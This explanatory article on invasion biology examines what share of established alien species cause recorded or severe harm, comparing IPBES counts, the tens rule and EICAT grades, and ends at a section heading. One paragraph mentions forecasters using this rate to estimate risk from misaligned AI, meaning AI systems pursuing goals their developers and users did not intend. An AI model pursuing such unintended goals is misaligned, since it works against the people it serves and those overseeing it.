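# How often established invasive species cause major harm, and what the rate implies for AI risk estimates

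## What do "established", "invasive" and "major harm" mean, and what is being counted?

A biological invasion starts when people carry a species outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident, and it gets loose there. Biologists call it an alien species, and an established alien species once it forms a self-sustaining population in the new region. Most established alien species have done little recorded damage, but a few have wiped out native species or cost billions of dollars.

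The rate at which established invasive species cause major harm can shift tenfold depending on what is counted. The usual starting point is the 2023 assessment by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). In its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 established alien species and label more than 3,500 of them invasive. Other biologists would apply that label to a different set of species.

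### The stages of an invasion

IPBES's glossary entry *invasion stages* lists four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. To move through them, a species has to overcome barriers such as geography, captivity and the need to survive and reproduce in the new place. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, presents a matching scheme that merges the barrier-based model botanists favoured with the stage-based model zoologists favoured.

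They illustrate the stages with the budgerigar, a small Australian parrot that people transported to Britain as a cage bird. Some escape, which counts as introduction, but they do not live long in the wild. On the island of Tresco, off south-west England, a free-flying population survived and bred between 1972 and 1975, apparently only because people fed and sheltered it. It did not count as established, because an established population must sustain itself. In Florida the budgerigar did establish and spread quite widely, then declined for unknown reasons. Blackburn and colleagues mention no damage from it anywhere.

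The emerald ash borer, a beetle that attacks ash trees, established itself in the United States, spread, and caused serious harm. Towns and homeowners had to treat their ash trees or remove and replace them. Aukema, Leung and colleagues (2011), in *Economic Impacts of Non-Native Forest Insects in the Continental United States*, estimated the cost to local governments alone at about $850 million a year.

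Blackburn and colleagues deliberately leave impact out of their framework, rather than making it a fifth stage after spread, because a species can cause harm before it spreads. A single fox that got onto Garden Island in Western Australia had an impact there without establishing a population. Other species spread widely with little apparent effect. The hawkweed *Hieracium lepidulum* may be one. When Meffin and co-workers introduced it experimentally to mountain plant communities in New Zealand, they found no significant impact. Blackburn and colleagues cite that experiment but warn that most widespread alien species that seem benign may seem so because nobody has found evidence of their impact. That warning also applies to the budgerigar.

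The budgerigar also shows that an invasion stage describes a population in a particular place. The species failed in Britain but became established in Florida, so a count of established species means little unless the region is specified.

### Two meanings of "invasive"

Many biologists call a species "invasive" if it has spread, whether or not it does harm. Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues (2000), in *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants*, proposed specific distances. A plant that spreads by seed is invasive if, in under 50 years, it produces offspring more than about 100 metres from where people introduced it. A plant that creeps by roots or stems is invasive if it spreads more than 6 metres in three years. They wanted the word to carry no suggestion of damage, and kept "pest" and "weed" for the 50–80 per cent of invaders that have harmful effects. They suggested "transformers" for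 the roughly 10 per cent of invasive plants that change the character of whole ecosystems over substantial areas. Soto, Balzani and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, also proposed defining "invasive" by rapid spread and classifying impact separately.

Policymakers generally use "invasive" to mean harmful. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, defines an invasive alien species as one whose introduction or spread threatens biological diversity. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's standard for grading alien species (IUCN 2020) notes that policy definitions commonly require threat or harm, and that scientific definitions do so less often. The largest counts use the IPBES definition, which requires that a species has established and spread and that there is evidence of its negative impacts.

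A hypothetical island shows how the choice of definitions changes the rate. The island has 200 established alien species, and 60 of them have spread far from where they arrived. Researchers have published evidence that 20 of those 60 have damaged native wildlife. Five of the 20 have eliminated at least one native species.

| | "Invasive" means spread | "Invasive" means spread and harm |
|---|---|---|
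| Number of invasive species | 60 | 20 |
| Share of established species that are invasive | 30% | 10% |
| Share of invasive species that have eliminated a native species | 8% | 25% |

Both columns describe the same island. The claims that "a quarter of invasive species cause extinctions" and that "8 per cent" do refer to the same five species. The harm-based definition gives the higher figure because it excludes every species without a record of damage.

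Dividing by the number of established species avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on how one uses the word "invasive". Five out of 200 is 2.5 per cent, a tenth of the highest figure in the table.

### The rate in question

The rate is therefore the number of established alien species that cause major harm divided by the number of all established alien species. It excludes the many introduced species that fail to establish. Biologists looking for insects to control *Mimosa pigra*, an invasive shrub in Australia, formally assessed at least 45 species, tested 32 of them in quarantine in Australia and released 14. They released one of the 14, the beetle *Sibinia fastigiata*, repeatedly, but it consistently failed to establish. A species that fails at first may still establish after a later introduction, as Blackburn and colleagues say starlings did in New York.

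Suppose people had brought 800 alien species to the invented island, of which the 200 established. For any one introduced species, the chance of severe harm by way of establishment is then the product of two rates:

(200 / 800) × (5 / 200) = 0.25 × 0.025 ≈ 0.6%

The 0.6 per cent figure might be more useful for deciding whether to let a new species in, while the 2.5 per cent figure is the one to use when a breeding population has just been found. The calculation leaves out harm from species that never establish, like the fox on Garden Island.

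### What counts as major harm

An established species causes major harm if it crosses either of two thresholds, one ecological and the other economic.

The ecological threshold is the local extinction of at least one native species. It comes from a scale called EICAT, the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa. Blackburn, Essl and colleagues (2014), in *A Unified Classification of Alien Species*, proposed the scale, and IUCN adopted a revised version as its standard in 2020. It has five grades:

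- Minimal Concern: researchers have looked for worse growth, breeding or other performance in native individuals and found none.
- Minor: native individuals do worse, but their populations do not shrink.
- Moderate: the population of at least one native species declines without dying out locally.
- Major: at least one native species dies out locally, but would be likely to return naturally if the alien species were gone.
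- Massive: at least one native species dies out, locally or worldwide, and would not return naturally.

A native species counts as able to return naturally if it would come back within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The top two EICAT grades, Major and Massive, are both severe ecological harm. "Major" with a capital refers only to the grade, while "major harm" covers both grades and economic damage. IUCN uses "harmful" for every grade from Moderate upwards, so a species it calls harmful need not have eliminated anything.

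This bar is lower than "causes extinctions" may suggest. Local extinction means that a native species has vanished from part or all of the area that the alien species has invaded. Losing one local population is enough, even if the native species thrives elsewhere. *The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa* (Vimercati, Probert and colleagues, 2022) explains that assessors gather evidence from the whole of a species' alien range and take the highest grade it reached anywhere. A plant that is harmless in forty countries but eliminates a native herb in one valley is therefore graded on its effect in that valley. When the main cause of a decline is unclear, IUCN tells assessors to assume that the alien species is responsible.

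All of that pushes grades up, while missing research pushes them down. Species that nobody has studied, or that arrived too recently for their effects to show, go into a separate category called Data Deficient. Anyone computing a rate has to decide whether to include these species in the denominator, and that decision can change the rate a great deal.

EICAT grades only the harm an alien species does to native species, so a grade doesn't show whether a region would be better off without the alien. If an alien shrub pushes out one native plant but feeds a native bird, EICAT grades only the first effect. Vimercati and colleagues built a companion scale, EICAT+, for benefits like the second.

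The economic threshold is damage at least as great as that of a named benchmark pest. This approach comes from Aukema and colleagues, who listed 455 plant-eating forest insects established in the continental United States, 62 of which had noticeably damaged living trees. They chose the most damaging species in each of the three main feeding groups as its "poster pest" and made a detailed estimate of its cost. They lacked such estimates for most of the other species, so they fitted curves to the number of low-, intermediate- and high-damage species in each group. They used these curves to estimate the chance that the next arrival would cost at least as much as the poster pest. For wood borers, the chance of at least matching the emerald ash borer's cost to local governments was 3.4 per cent, with a 90 per cent credible interval from 0.4 to 7.2 per cent.

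This threshold depends on the pest. The emerald ash borer costs local governments about $850 million a year, the hemlock woolly adelgid (a sap feeder) $66 million and the gypsy moth (a leaf feeder) $50 million. A new insect could match the gypsy moth while costing about a seventeenth as much as the ash borer. These figures are lower bounds because Aukema and colleagues left out indirect costs and most effects on ecosystems.

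EICAT deliberately excludes economic damage, so a species can cross one threshold without crossing the other. A beetle that kills millions of street trees may cross the economic threshold without eliminating any native species, while a snail that eliminates another snail species on a remote island may cause no economic damage.

### Three rates that people confuse

Even with the thresholds fixed, it's easy to quote the wrong percentage. The invented island had 1,000 native species, 20 of which have died out there. The five destructive alien species had a part in 12 of those losses. One of them, a rat, eliminated eight native species, and the other four eliminated one each. Hunting and land clearance caused the remaining eight losses.

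Of the 200 established alien species, 5 do severe harm, or 2.5 per cent. The rat eliminates 8 of the 1,000 native species, or 0.8 per cent, and each of the other four harmful invaders eliminates 0.1 per cent. But 12 of the 20 extinctions, or 60 per cent, involve an invader.

These percentages can change independently. If 800 more harmless weeds become established, the share of alien species that do severe harm drops from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent, while the rat's toll and the share of extinctions involving invaders do not change. If instead land clearance destroys another 180 native species, the share of extinctions involving invaders falls to 6 per cent, even though the invaders are as dangerous as before.

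Roy and colleagues report that invasive alien species contributed, alone or with other causes, to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions. This figure is a share of extinctions, not the chance that an invader will drive a species extinct or the fraction of native species that a typical invader removes.

### Who uses the rate

Border agencies have the most direct use for this rate. The case for spending on inspections and quarantines rests on the damage they avert, which depends on how many new species would otherwise establish and how often one turns out to be very destructive. Even a small rate per species can add up to a substantial risk when species keep arriving. Aukema and colleagues estimated a 32 per cent chance that another highly destructive borer would invade the United States within ten years. If each new borer has a 3.4 per cent chance of matching the ash borer, that corresponds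 to about eleven new borers over the decade.

Conservation managers must decide where to spend a limited budget once species have established. Some commentators argue, controversially, that managers should ignore whether a species is alien and consider only whether it does net harm. Blackburn and colleagues proposed their 2014 classification partly to distinguish damaging species from the rest. IUCN cautions against setting priorities by grade alone, because a grade does not cover how a species arrives or other features of its biology that a risk assessment needs.

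Some forecasters have also used this rate to estimate the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. They use it as a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a stated group. Forecasters use base rates when a new risk has no track record of its own.

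## What share of established alien species cause any recorded harm?

About 9.5 per cent of established alien species have a recorded harmful effect somewhere in the world. Roy and colleagues count more than 3,500 invasive species among more than 37,000 established ones. They use IPBES's definition of "invasive", which requires harm and so excludes species that have merely spread. The count includes harm of every size, from stunted growth in a native plant to the local extinctions that 218 of the species have caused.

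The share differs a good deal between groups of organisms:

| Group | Established alien species | With documented impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 19,365 | 1,061 | 5.5% |
| Invertebrates | 8,282 | 1,852 | 22.4% |
| Vertebrates | 3,242 | 461 | 14.2% |
| Microbes, including fungi | 1,257 | 141 | 11.2% |
| All four groups | 32,146 | 3,515 | 10.9% |

These numbers come from *Impacts of invasive alien species on nature, nature's contributions to people*, the impacts chapter of the IPBES assessment, by Bacher, Galil and colleagues. Roy and colleagues round the group shares to 6, 22, 14 and 11 per cent. The table's total is about 5,000 species below the headline count, and the missing species affect the rates.

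### How IPBES compiled the list

Bacher and colleagues searched papers, books, agency reports, sources of Indigenous and local knowledge, and existing databases, including InvaCost, a public database of the published monetary costs of invasions. They adapted the search to each region and group because some regions have far more scientific literature than others. From each document they noted where the impact occurred, which alien species caused it, what it affected and whether the effect was good or bad. According to IPBES's description of the database, a record qualified only if it rested on published direct evidence of an impact. The search produced 24,129 reports.

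A species can be missing from the list because it is harmless or because nobody has studied it. Bacher and colleagues found no impact studies for many alien species, and they think the real percentages are probably higher than theirs. About 95 per cent of their sources are in English. Africa has the least coverage, with roughly one impact report for every four established species, compared with one for every two or three in the other regions.

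The list of established species also has gaps, which have the opposite effect if harmless species are more likely to go unrecorded. The denominator is then too small, and the harmful share comes out too high. For example, people are more likely to notice a new beetle that kills trees than one that eats dead leaves. This probably matters most for invertebrates and microbes, for which *Trends and status of alien and invasive alien species*, by Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues, reports large gaps in the data. Some of the 22 per cent for invertebrates may therefore reflect how people find alien invertebrates. Nobody has measured which of the two errors is larger, so it isn't safe to assume that the true rate is higher than the recorded one.

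### Why the groups add up to only 32,000

In their chapter counting established species, Seebens and colleagues give a total of 37,215 in one place and 37,591 in another. Adding up the rows for plants, vertebrates and microbes in their table of species by group, and using the top value of any range, gives exactly the denominators that Bacher and colleagues use.

The invertebrates are the exception. Insects, molluscs and crustaceans add up to 8,282, the figure Bacher and colleagues use, but the table also has 500 arachnids (spiders, mites and their relatives), which they apparently left out. That still leaves 4,569 species unaccounted for, most of them probably from groups with no row in the table, such as worms, jellyfish and sea squirts.

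Some harmful species belong to those groups. One is the sea walnut, a comb jelly that helped cause the collapse of anchovy populations in the Black Sea. It is counted among the harmful invertebrates, but its harmless relatives are missing from the denominator, so 22 per cent is too high. Adding the arachnids back lowers the figure to 21 per cent. If all of the roughly 5,000 missing species were invertebrates, it would fall to 14 per cent.

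The plant and vertebrate rates are also uncertain because specialist databases of plants, birds and mammals apply stricter tests of establishment than general ones, and so list fewer species. Seebens and colleagues give from 13,081 to 18,543 established vascular plants, depending on the database. Using the lowest counts raises the harmful share from 5.5 to 7.6 per cent for plants and from 14 to 17 per cent for vertebrates.

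Of all 37,215 established alien species, 3,515 (9.4 per cent) cause recorded harm. This figure is better than 10.9 per cent because its denominator includes the groups that the smaller total omits.

### A documented impact is not always harm

The 3,515 species are those with documented impacts, and some of those impacts are good. Bacher (the chapter's first author), Ryan-Colton and colleagues later published the database as the *Global Impacts Dataset of Invasive Alien Species (GIDIAS)* (2025), which covers positive, negative and neutral impacts. Black wattle, an Australian tree, has both harmful and beneficial impacts. It deprives South Africa of an estimated 577 million cubic metres of water a year, but it also supplies a tanning industry and gives rural communities firewood and building materials. Bacher and colleagues record the harm and the benefits separately and do not calculate a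 net impact.

Of the established alien species, 1,623 (4.4 per cent) had recorded negative effects on native species. Positive effects were recorded for 361, of which 280 also had negative ones. That leaves 81 whose only clear effect on native species was good, though some of these may harm people. There were also 1,560 species, some of which may also be counted above, that had changed an ecosystem property such as soil chemistry without anyone establishing whether native species gained or lost.

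On this evidence, between 4.4 and 9.4 per cent of established alien species have caused recorded harm of any kind, to native species or to people. Seebens and colleagues report that about 200 new alien species establish each year. If these resemble the species already counted, about 9 of each year's 200 would eventually have a record of harming native species, and about 19 would have a documented impact of some sort.

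Seebens and colleagues also report a larger count of 5,256 invasive species, or 14 per cent of those established, from the Global Register of Introduced and Invasive Species (GRIIS). They attribute the difference from the 3,515 to different approaches and data sources. GRIIS labels species as invasive country by country, and the 5,256 are the species with that label, whether or not Bacher and colleagues found a published observation of an impact.

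### The tens rule

Biologists had a rule of thumb that gave a similar answer long before these counts existed. In *The Varying Success of Invaders*, Williamson and Fitter (1996) proposed that about one in ten imported species gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. Most later authors test only the last two steps, which together imply that about one introduced species in a hundred becomes a pest.

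Williamson and Fitter used "ten per cent" loosely, to mean anything from 5 to 20 per cent at each step. Over two steps, that allows between 0.25 and 4 per cent of introduced species to become pests. By "pest" they meant a species with a negative economic effect, so a plant that crowded out rare wildflowers without costing anyone money would not have counted.

People have applied the tens rule worldwide, but the original evidence for it was thin. NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from a climate adaptation research centre in the north-eastern United States, describes that evidence as small samples of species from a handful of places in Great Britain and Australia.

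Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, ran the first large test of the tens rule on vertebrates. They tracked all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent that people had introduced to the other. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those became invasive. The resulting share, about a quarter of all introduced species, is twenty-five times what the tens rule predicts. But they counted a species as invasive if it had spread, so these figures don't measure harm.

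Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, extended the test to mammal and bird introductions worldwide. On average, 79 per cent of introduced mammals became established, and 63 per cent of those became invasive. The figures for birds were 50 and 34 per cent. He notes that many invasive species cause damage, which implies that a species could be invasive in his sense without causing any.

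Four years later, a broader review by Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, collected published tests of six leading ideas, including the tens rule, and classified each test by whether it supported the idea. The best-supported ideas concerned how an invader interacts with its new ecosystem, for example by escaping its natural enemies, and the tens rule had less support. The results are hard to interpret for the rule's last step, though, because a test that measures spread cannot refute a claim about economic damage.

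William Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley (2024, *Ecological Applications*) carried out the largest test on plants. They used distribution data from hundreds of locations, covering 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. The 9,501 are presumably the established plants that have not become invasive, because the two numbers add up to 12,425 and NE CASC describes "more than 12,000 species". The average invasion rate was 17 per cent when calculated by country and 25 per cent by continent. NE CASC concludes that a "twenties rule" would serve better than a tens rule.

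That conclusion is slightly unfair to Williamson and Fitter, because 17 per cent is within the range they allowed and only the continental figure is outside it. NE CASC recommends keeping the tens rule for most of its region, since states and provinces in the north-eastern United States and Canada averaged 11.1 per cent.

Vilà, Basnou and colleagues came closest to testing the tens rule's claim about pests in *How well do we understand the impacts of alien species on ecosystem services?* (2010). They went through a European inventory of more than 10,000 alien species and found documented ecological impacts for 1,094 (about 11 per cent) and economic impacts for 1,347 (about 13 per cent). The inventory includes some species that have not established, so the shares of established species would be somewhat higher. Even so, the economic figure fits the tens rule well.

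### Why the rates differ

Published rates range from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent, mostly because researchers have measured different things. In the table below, only counts that use the same criterion are comparable, and even those cover different species groups and areas.

| Criterion | Source | Group and area | Share that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented harm to native species | Bacher and colleagues | All groups, world | 4.4% |
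| Documented ecological impact | Vilà and colleagues | Plants and animals, Europe | 11% of all aliens |
| Any documented impact | Bacher and colleagues | All groups, world | 9.4% |
| Economic impact | Williamson and Fitter | Small samples, mainly Britain and Australia | about 10% (5–20%) |
| Economic impact | Vilà and colleagues | Plants and animals, Europe | 13% of all aliens |
| Noticeable damage to living trees | Aukema and colleagues | Plant-eating forest insects, continental US | 14% |
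| Classed as invasive | Seebens and colleagues, from GRIIS | All groups, world | 14% |
| Classed as invasive | Pfadenhauer and Bradley | Plants, by country and by continent | 17–25% |
| Spread | Jeschke and Strayer | Vertebrates, Europe and North America | about 50% |
| Spread | Jeschke | Mammals; birds, world | 63%; 34% |

The share depends most on whether a study counts damage or spread. All the counts of documented damage fall between 4 and 14 per cent, although they cover different places and organisms. The rates for spread range from 34 to 63 per cent. The vertebrate studies therefore show that established mammals, birds and fish often spread, but not that as many cause harm. In the IPBES count, 14 per cent of established vertebrates have a documented impact.

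Pfadenhauer and Bradley's rate is harder to classify. NE CASC says it measures negative impacts, as the IPBES count does. But Pfadenhauer and Bradley count 2,924 invasive plants, nearly three times the 1,061 for which Bacher and colleagues found documented impacts. The most likely explanation is that classing a plant as invasive takes less evidence than publishing a direct observation of its effects. If so, their rate should be grouped with the GRIIS count.

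Rates differ between groups of species even under a single criterion. In Jeschke's data, mammals spread nearly twice as often as birds. In the IPBES count, the rate of documented impacts is two and a half to four times as high for invertebrates as for plants, depending on which group the missing species belong to. Plants pull the overall rate down because they make up about half of all established species, so a forecaster who used that rate would mostly be using a rate for plants.

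The rate can also rise with the size of the area, even if the species are no more harmful, because a species counts as invasive for a continent if it is invasive in just one country. Suppose the same 100 alien plants have established in each of a continent's three countries, and each country classes 10 of them as invasive. Five plants are on all three lists, and each country has five more that are on no other list. Each country's rate is 10 per cent, but the continent has 5 + 15 = 20 invasive plants out of 100, so its rate is 20 per cent.

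The effect is weaker if the countries have different established plants, because pooling them then also enlarges the denominator. Countries on real continents share some but not all of their established plants, which fits the rise from 17 to 25 per cent that Pfadenhauer and Bradley found. A species can also be labelled invasive in some places and not in others. GRIIS classes water hyacinth, its most widespread invasive species, as invasive in only 74 regions, while the database behind Seebens and colleagues' chapter covers 264 locations.

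IPBES has a lower rate for plants (5.5 per cent) than Pfadenhauer and Bradley do (17 to 25 per cent), and scale cannot explain the difference. The IPBES count covers the whole world, where a plant has the most chances to cause harm somewhere, so scale alone should make its rate the higher of the two. The difference in criterion must therefore outweigh the effect of scale.

The right scale depends on the question. For a country that has just found a breeding population of a new plant, the relevant rate is how often such plants cause trouble in similar countries. A worldwide rate would exaggerate the danger because it counts a species as harmful if it has caused trouble in any of the places it has reached.

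The rate also varies with climate and geography, at least for plants. NE CASC reports rates of up to 33 per cent on tropical islands and as low as 7.2 per cent on some mainlands, and advises risk assessors to use a local rate instead of a global one. Jeschke, by contrast, found no significant link between the success of mammals and birds and the size of the island or continent that received them. Both results can be right, since they concern different organisms and probably different criteria. Islands might be easier for alien plants to damage without being easier for mammals such as rats to spread across.

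### The problem of failed introductions

Defenders of the tens rule can object that the tests against it rely on biased records, because people often don't record an introduced species that dies out within a season or two. Suppose people release 100 species, of which 10 establish and 1 becomes a pest, in line with the rule. If researchers find records of only 20 of the 90 failures, they will count 30 introductions and conclude that a third established.

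This is a fair objection to the high establishment rates for vertebrates. Many early introductions of birds and mammals were deliberate, and societies existed to promote them, so people had reason to keep records. Fewer failures probably went unrecorded than for insects that arrive unseen in cargo, but Jeschke's 79 per cent for mammals may well be too high. He also had no worldwide data on propagule pressure (how many animals people released and how often), so he could not tell how much of the mammals' success came from repeated attempts.

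But the objection applies only to the first step, from introduction to establishment. Unrecorded failures don't change the share of established species that do harm, because that share is calculated only from species that did establish. In the example, researchers who miss 70 failures still find 10 established species and 1 pest, which gives 10 per cent.

A large number of unnoticed established species could distort the second step. For mammals, the undercount would have to be implausibly large. Bringing Jeschke's 63 per cent down to 10 would require more than six times as many established mammals as he counted, with none of the extra ones spreading. Seebens and colleagues describe mammals as among the best documented alien animals. An undercount that large is much more plausible for insects.

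## What share cause severe ecological harm?

About 0.6 per cent of established alien species, or one in 170, are known from published records to have eliminated a native species from at least part of the area they invaded. Bacher and colleagues found evidence that 218 species had caused such local extinctions, a number that IPBES treats as a minimum. Those 218 are 6 per cent of the roughly 3,500 species with any documented impact.

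The 3,500 species include some that affect only people, such as a crop pest that does not harm native plants. Of the 1,623 species recorded as harming native species, 13 per cent have caused a local extinction.

If the 200 or so species that become established each year follow the same pattern as earlier ones, roughly one of them will eventually be recorded as causing a local extinction.

### Which groups cause local extinctions

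Together, the 218 species caused 1,215 documented local extinctions. Vertebrates caused about half of these, although they make up only a tenth of the established species in the breakdown by group.

| Group | Established alien species | Local extinctions caused | Extinctions per 100 established species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 19,365 | 187 | 1.0 |
| Invertebrates | 8,282 | 394 | 4.8 |
| Vertebrates | 3,242 | 619 | 19.1 |
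| Microbes, including fungi | 1,257 | 15 | 1.2 |
| All four groups | 32,146 | 1,215 | 3.8 |

Cats, rats, red foxes and goats are among the most frequent causes. Ants are prominent among the invertebrates, particularly the Argentine ant, the yellow crazy ant and the red imported fire ant. In the sea, by contrast, invertebrates caused 48 per cent of the local extinctions and plants (here including seaweeds) caused 35 per cent.

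The last column of the table counts extinctions, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of alien vertebrates do severe harm. A few species like the black rat may account for many of the 619 extinctions attributed to vertebrates. The caption of a chart in IPBES's factsheet *Messages from the summary for policymakers* almost certainly mislabels shares of extinctions as shares of species. It says vertebrates make up 50.9 per cent of the invasive species that cause local extinctions, which would be 111 of the 218. But 50.9 per cent is exactly the vertebrates' share of the 1,215 extinctions, and the figures for the other three groups match in the same way. The number of vertebrates among the 218 could therefore be well above or below 111.

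### What counts as a documented local extinction

Each of the 1,215 losses is of a native population in a particular place, so a native species that disappears from five islands can count five times. The losses involve 255 native species, which disappeared from nearly five places each on average.

The database includes an impact only if there is published direct evidence of it, and a local extinction counts only if the native population is gone. On the subantarctic island of South Georgia, rats nearly wiped out a songbird, the South Georgia pipit, but it has been recovering since people eradicated the rats. This counts as a population decline. Declines are much more common than local extinctions. Bacher and colleagues recorded 4,282 declines, caused by 766 alien species.

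An alien species can eliminate a native population by interbreeding with it. Mallards, for example, breed with native ducks until no pure native birds remain. About a fifth of reports of harmful interbreeding describe a local extinction, compared with 12 per cent of reports of predation.

Some of the 1,215 cases may be wrong. Researchers often infer an effect by comparing invaded sites with uninvaded ones. Clarke and McGeoch (2023) point out in *Invasive alien insects represent a clear but variable threat to biodiversity* that the native animals may have moved away instead of dying, or that something else may have driven them out and let the alien species in. So 218 isn't a strict minimum, although IPBES is probably right that it is too low.

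### Grading whole groups

The IPBES database is a poor source for the share of *studied* species that do severe harm, because it has no reliable count of species studied and found harmless. Bacher and colleagues warn that GIDIAS, the published version of the database, has incomplete records of studies that found no clear harm or benefit, because most of the searches weren't looking for such studies.

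Assessments that start from a list of species and include a search for evidence on each one avoid part of this problem. They use the EICAT scale, whose top two grades, Major and Massive, mean at least one local extinction.

Clarke and McGeoch did this for insects. From 590 species that biologists already regarded as an environmental concern, they selected 352 across 19 orders, which are broad groups such as beetles or flies. They searched the scientific literature for each species under its Latin name and all its synonyms. Sixteen had no alien population, which left 336. Only 125 of these had any usable evidence of an effect on native species. They classified the other 211 as Data Deficient, even though all of them had been listed as a concern.

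Clarke and McGeoch graded 28 pieces of evidence Major and none Massive. They don't say how many species the 28 cover, but they link 13 insects to local extinctions or equally severe effects: eight ants, two forms of honeybee, two beetles and a fly. One of the beetles, *Merizodus soledadinus*, probably ate a native wingless fly to local extinction on the Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean. The real number may be a little higher than 13, because Clarke and McGeoch also describe severe damage by plant-feeders such as the hemlock woolly adelgid without saying whether any native population disappeared.

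In a smaller study, *Gastropods alien to South Africa cause severe environmental harm*, Kesner and Kumschick (2018) assessed all 34 snails and slugs on a list of species alien to South Africa, using evidence from everywhere each had invaded. They found evidence for 26 species and graded four Major, eight Moderate, twelve Minor, two Minimal Concern and none Massive.

Bacher and colleagues drew on existing global reviews for birds, amphibians, ants and hoofed mammals when they built their database, so the 1,215 should already include any local extinctions in those reviews.

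### What to do with species nobody has studied

The snails and slugs are few enough to show how much the unstudied species matter. Suppose that *x* of the eight Data Deficient species would turn out to be Major if somebody studied them. The share that does severe harm is then

(4 + *x*) / 34

If all eight are harmless, *x* is 0 and the share is 4/34, or 12 per cent. The other common approach leaves the eight out, which gives 4/26, or 15 per cent. This assumes that unstudied species are as dangerous as studied ones, so about 1.2 of the eight would be Major.

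That assumption may not hold, so 15 per cent is not an upper bound. If all eight were Major, the share would be 12/34, or 35 per cent. It could be higher still if some existing grades are too low. Ten of the twelve Minor grades are based on three papers or fewer. Clarke and McGeoch note that a low grade usually means that nobody has found worse harm, not that researchers have ruled it out.

The 12 per cent isn't a strict lower bound either, because Kesner and Kumschick had low confidence in all four Major grades. If one of those grades is too high and the unstudied species are harmless, the share falls to 9 per cent.

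The same calculation gives much wider ranges for the insects and for established species as a whole:

| | Unstudied species harmless | Unstudied species left out | Unstudied species all severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snails and slugs alien to South Africa | 12% | 15% | 35% |
| Insects of environmental concern | 4% | 10% | 67% |
| All established alien species | 0.6% | 13% | 96% |

The "studied" species in the bottom row are the 1,704 with a recorded effect, good or bad, on native species. The 96 per cent is not a credible estimate, but the records alone can't rule it out, because we have no evidence either way about what most established species do to native ones.

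### Which figure is closer to the truth?

Leaving out the unstudied species probably overstates the danger, because researchers tend to study species that already look harmful. Clarke and McGeoch cite earlier work on alien birds which found that the species without impact data tended to have arrived recently and to occupy small areas. These species have had less opportunity to eliminate anything, though some may do so later.

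The citrus long-horned beetle, a pest of fruit trees, is one exception. Clarke and McGeoch found no evidence that it harms native species and put it in the Data Deficient category, but officials worry about it enough to act before it can do much damage to native plants. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that the beetle is harmless.

The rates for insects and snails also don't generalize to all 37,000 established species. The insects came from a list of species suspected of causing harm, so their rates are higher than those of a random sample would be. The snails and slugs came from South Africa's list, which contains too many widespread species because a species that has invaded fifty countries is much more likely to appear on it than one that has invaded only two. Widespread species have the most chances to do severe harm somewhere.

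The true share for all established species is therefore likely much closer to 0.6 per cent than to 13 per cent, but 0.6 per cent is probably too low because some harm may have gone unnoticed. More than 35,000 established species have no recorded effect, positive or negative, on native species. If 1 per cent of them had eliminated a native population unnoticed, that would add about 350 species to the 218 known to have done so and raise the share to 1.5 per cent.

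Unnoticed cases of severe harm are more likely to involve invertebrates and microbes than mammals or birds. People would probably notice if an alien predator ate the last ground-nesting bird on an island, but they'd be much less likely to notice an alien mite displacing a native one in the soil, especially if no biologist had ever listed the mites there.

### Severe harm turns up where researchers look

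Among the snails and slugs, the species with the worst grades are also the most studied. The four Major species have an average of 15 papers each on their environmental effects. The Moderate species have about 6, and those with lower grades have 3.

The most likely reason is that biologists study a species more once it causes harm, such as when a snail starts eliminating native snails. But extra research would produce worse grades even if all the species were equally harmful, because each grade is based on the worst result anybody has found. Suppose each paper on a species has a 5 per cent chance of documenting a local extinction. A species with 3 papers then has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14 per cent chance of being graded Major. With 15 papers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54 per cent.

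A lack of papers on a species is somewhat reassuring if researchers tend to study species that are already causing harm, but not if harm goes unnoticed until someone studies the species. Both probably happen, and the number of papers alone can't distinguish between them.

Among the insects, too, species with more papers are more often linked to severe harm. Clarke and McGeoch found an average of five papers per species with evidence, but seven species had between 15 and 50 each. At least three of those seven (the honeybee, the Argentine ant and the red imported fire ant) are among the 13 linked to severe harm, compared with at most 10 of the other 118.

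Money and location also affect what gets studied. Farmers and governments pay for research on insects that damage crops, but much less of that research looks at native species. After allowing for the total amount of research on each insect, Clarke and McGeoch found less evidence of environmental effects for economic pests than for other insects. North America, Western Europe and Oceania supplied 75 per cent of the insect evidence. There are large gaps even in well-studied regions. Denmark has at least 43 alien insects, but only the harlequin ladybird has evidence of an environmental effect there.

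GIDIAS shows the same unevenness on a larger scale. It has 22,865 records for 3,353 species, or about seven per species, drawn from more than 6,700 sources. In the version that IPBES used, vertebrates have 11 reports per species and plants have 10, while invertebrates and microbes have 4 or 5. Part of the vertebrates' high toll in local extinctions may therefore come from closer study, though I expect most of it is real, given the harm cats and rats do on islands.

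Europe and North America together account for 58 per cent of the GIDIAS records of effects on nature. Africa accounts for only 9 per cent, although Bacher and colleagues have records from 96 per cent of African countries.

Many species are missing from GIDIAS. *The rarest invaders*, a study of plants that are threatened in their native range but have spread elsewhere, found 11 of the 89 species it looked for in the dataset.

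We can infer little about the effects of the other 78 from their absence from the dataset, and *The rarest invaders* covers only a small part of the world's alien plants. For alien fish, *A Global Account of Established Non‐Native Fish Species* also found so little in GIDIAS on the types and mechanisms of impact that it searched the literature again by hand.

### One bad place is enough

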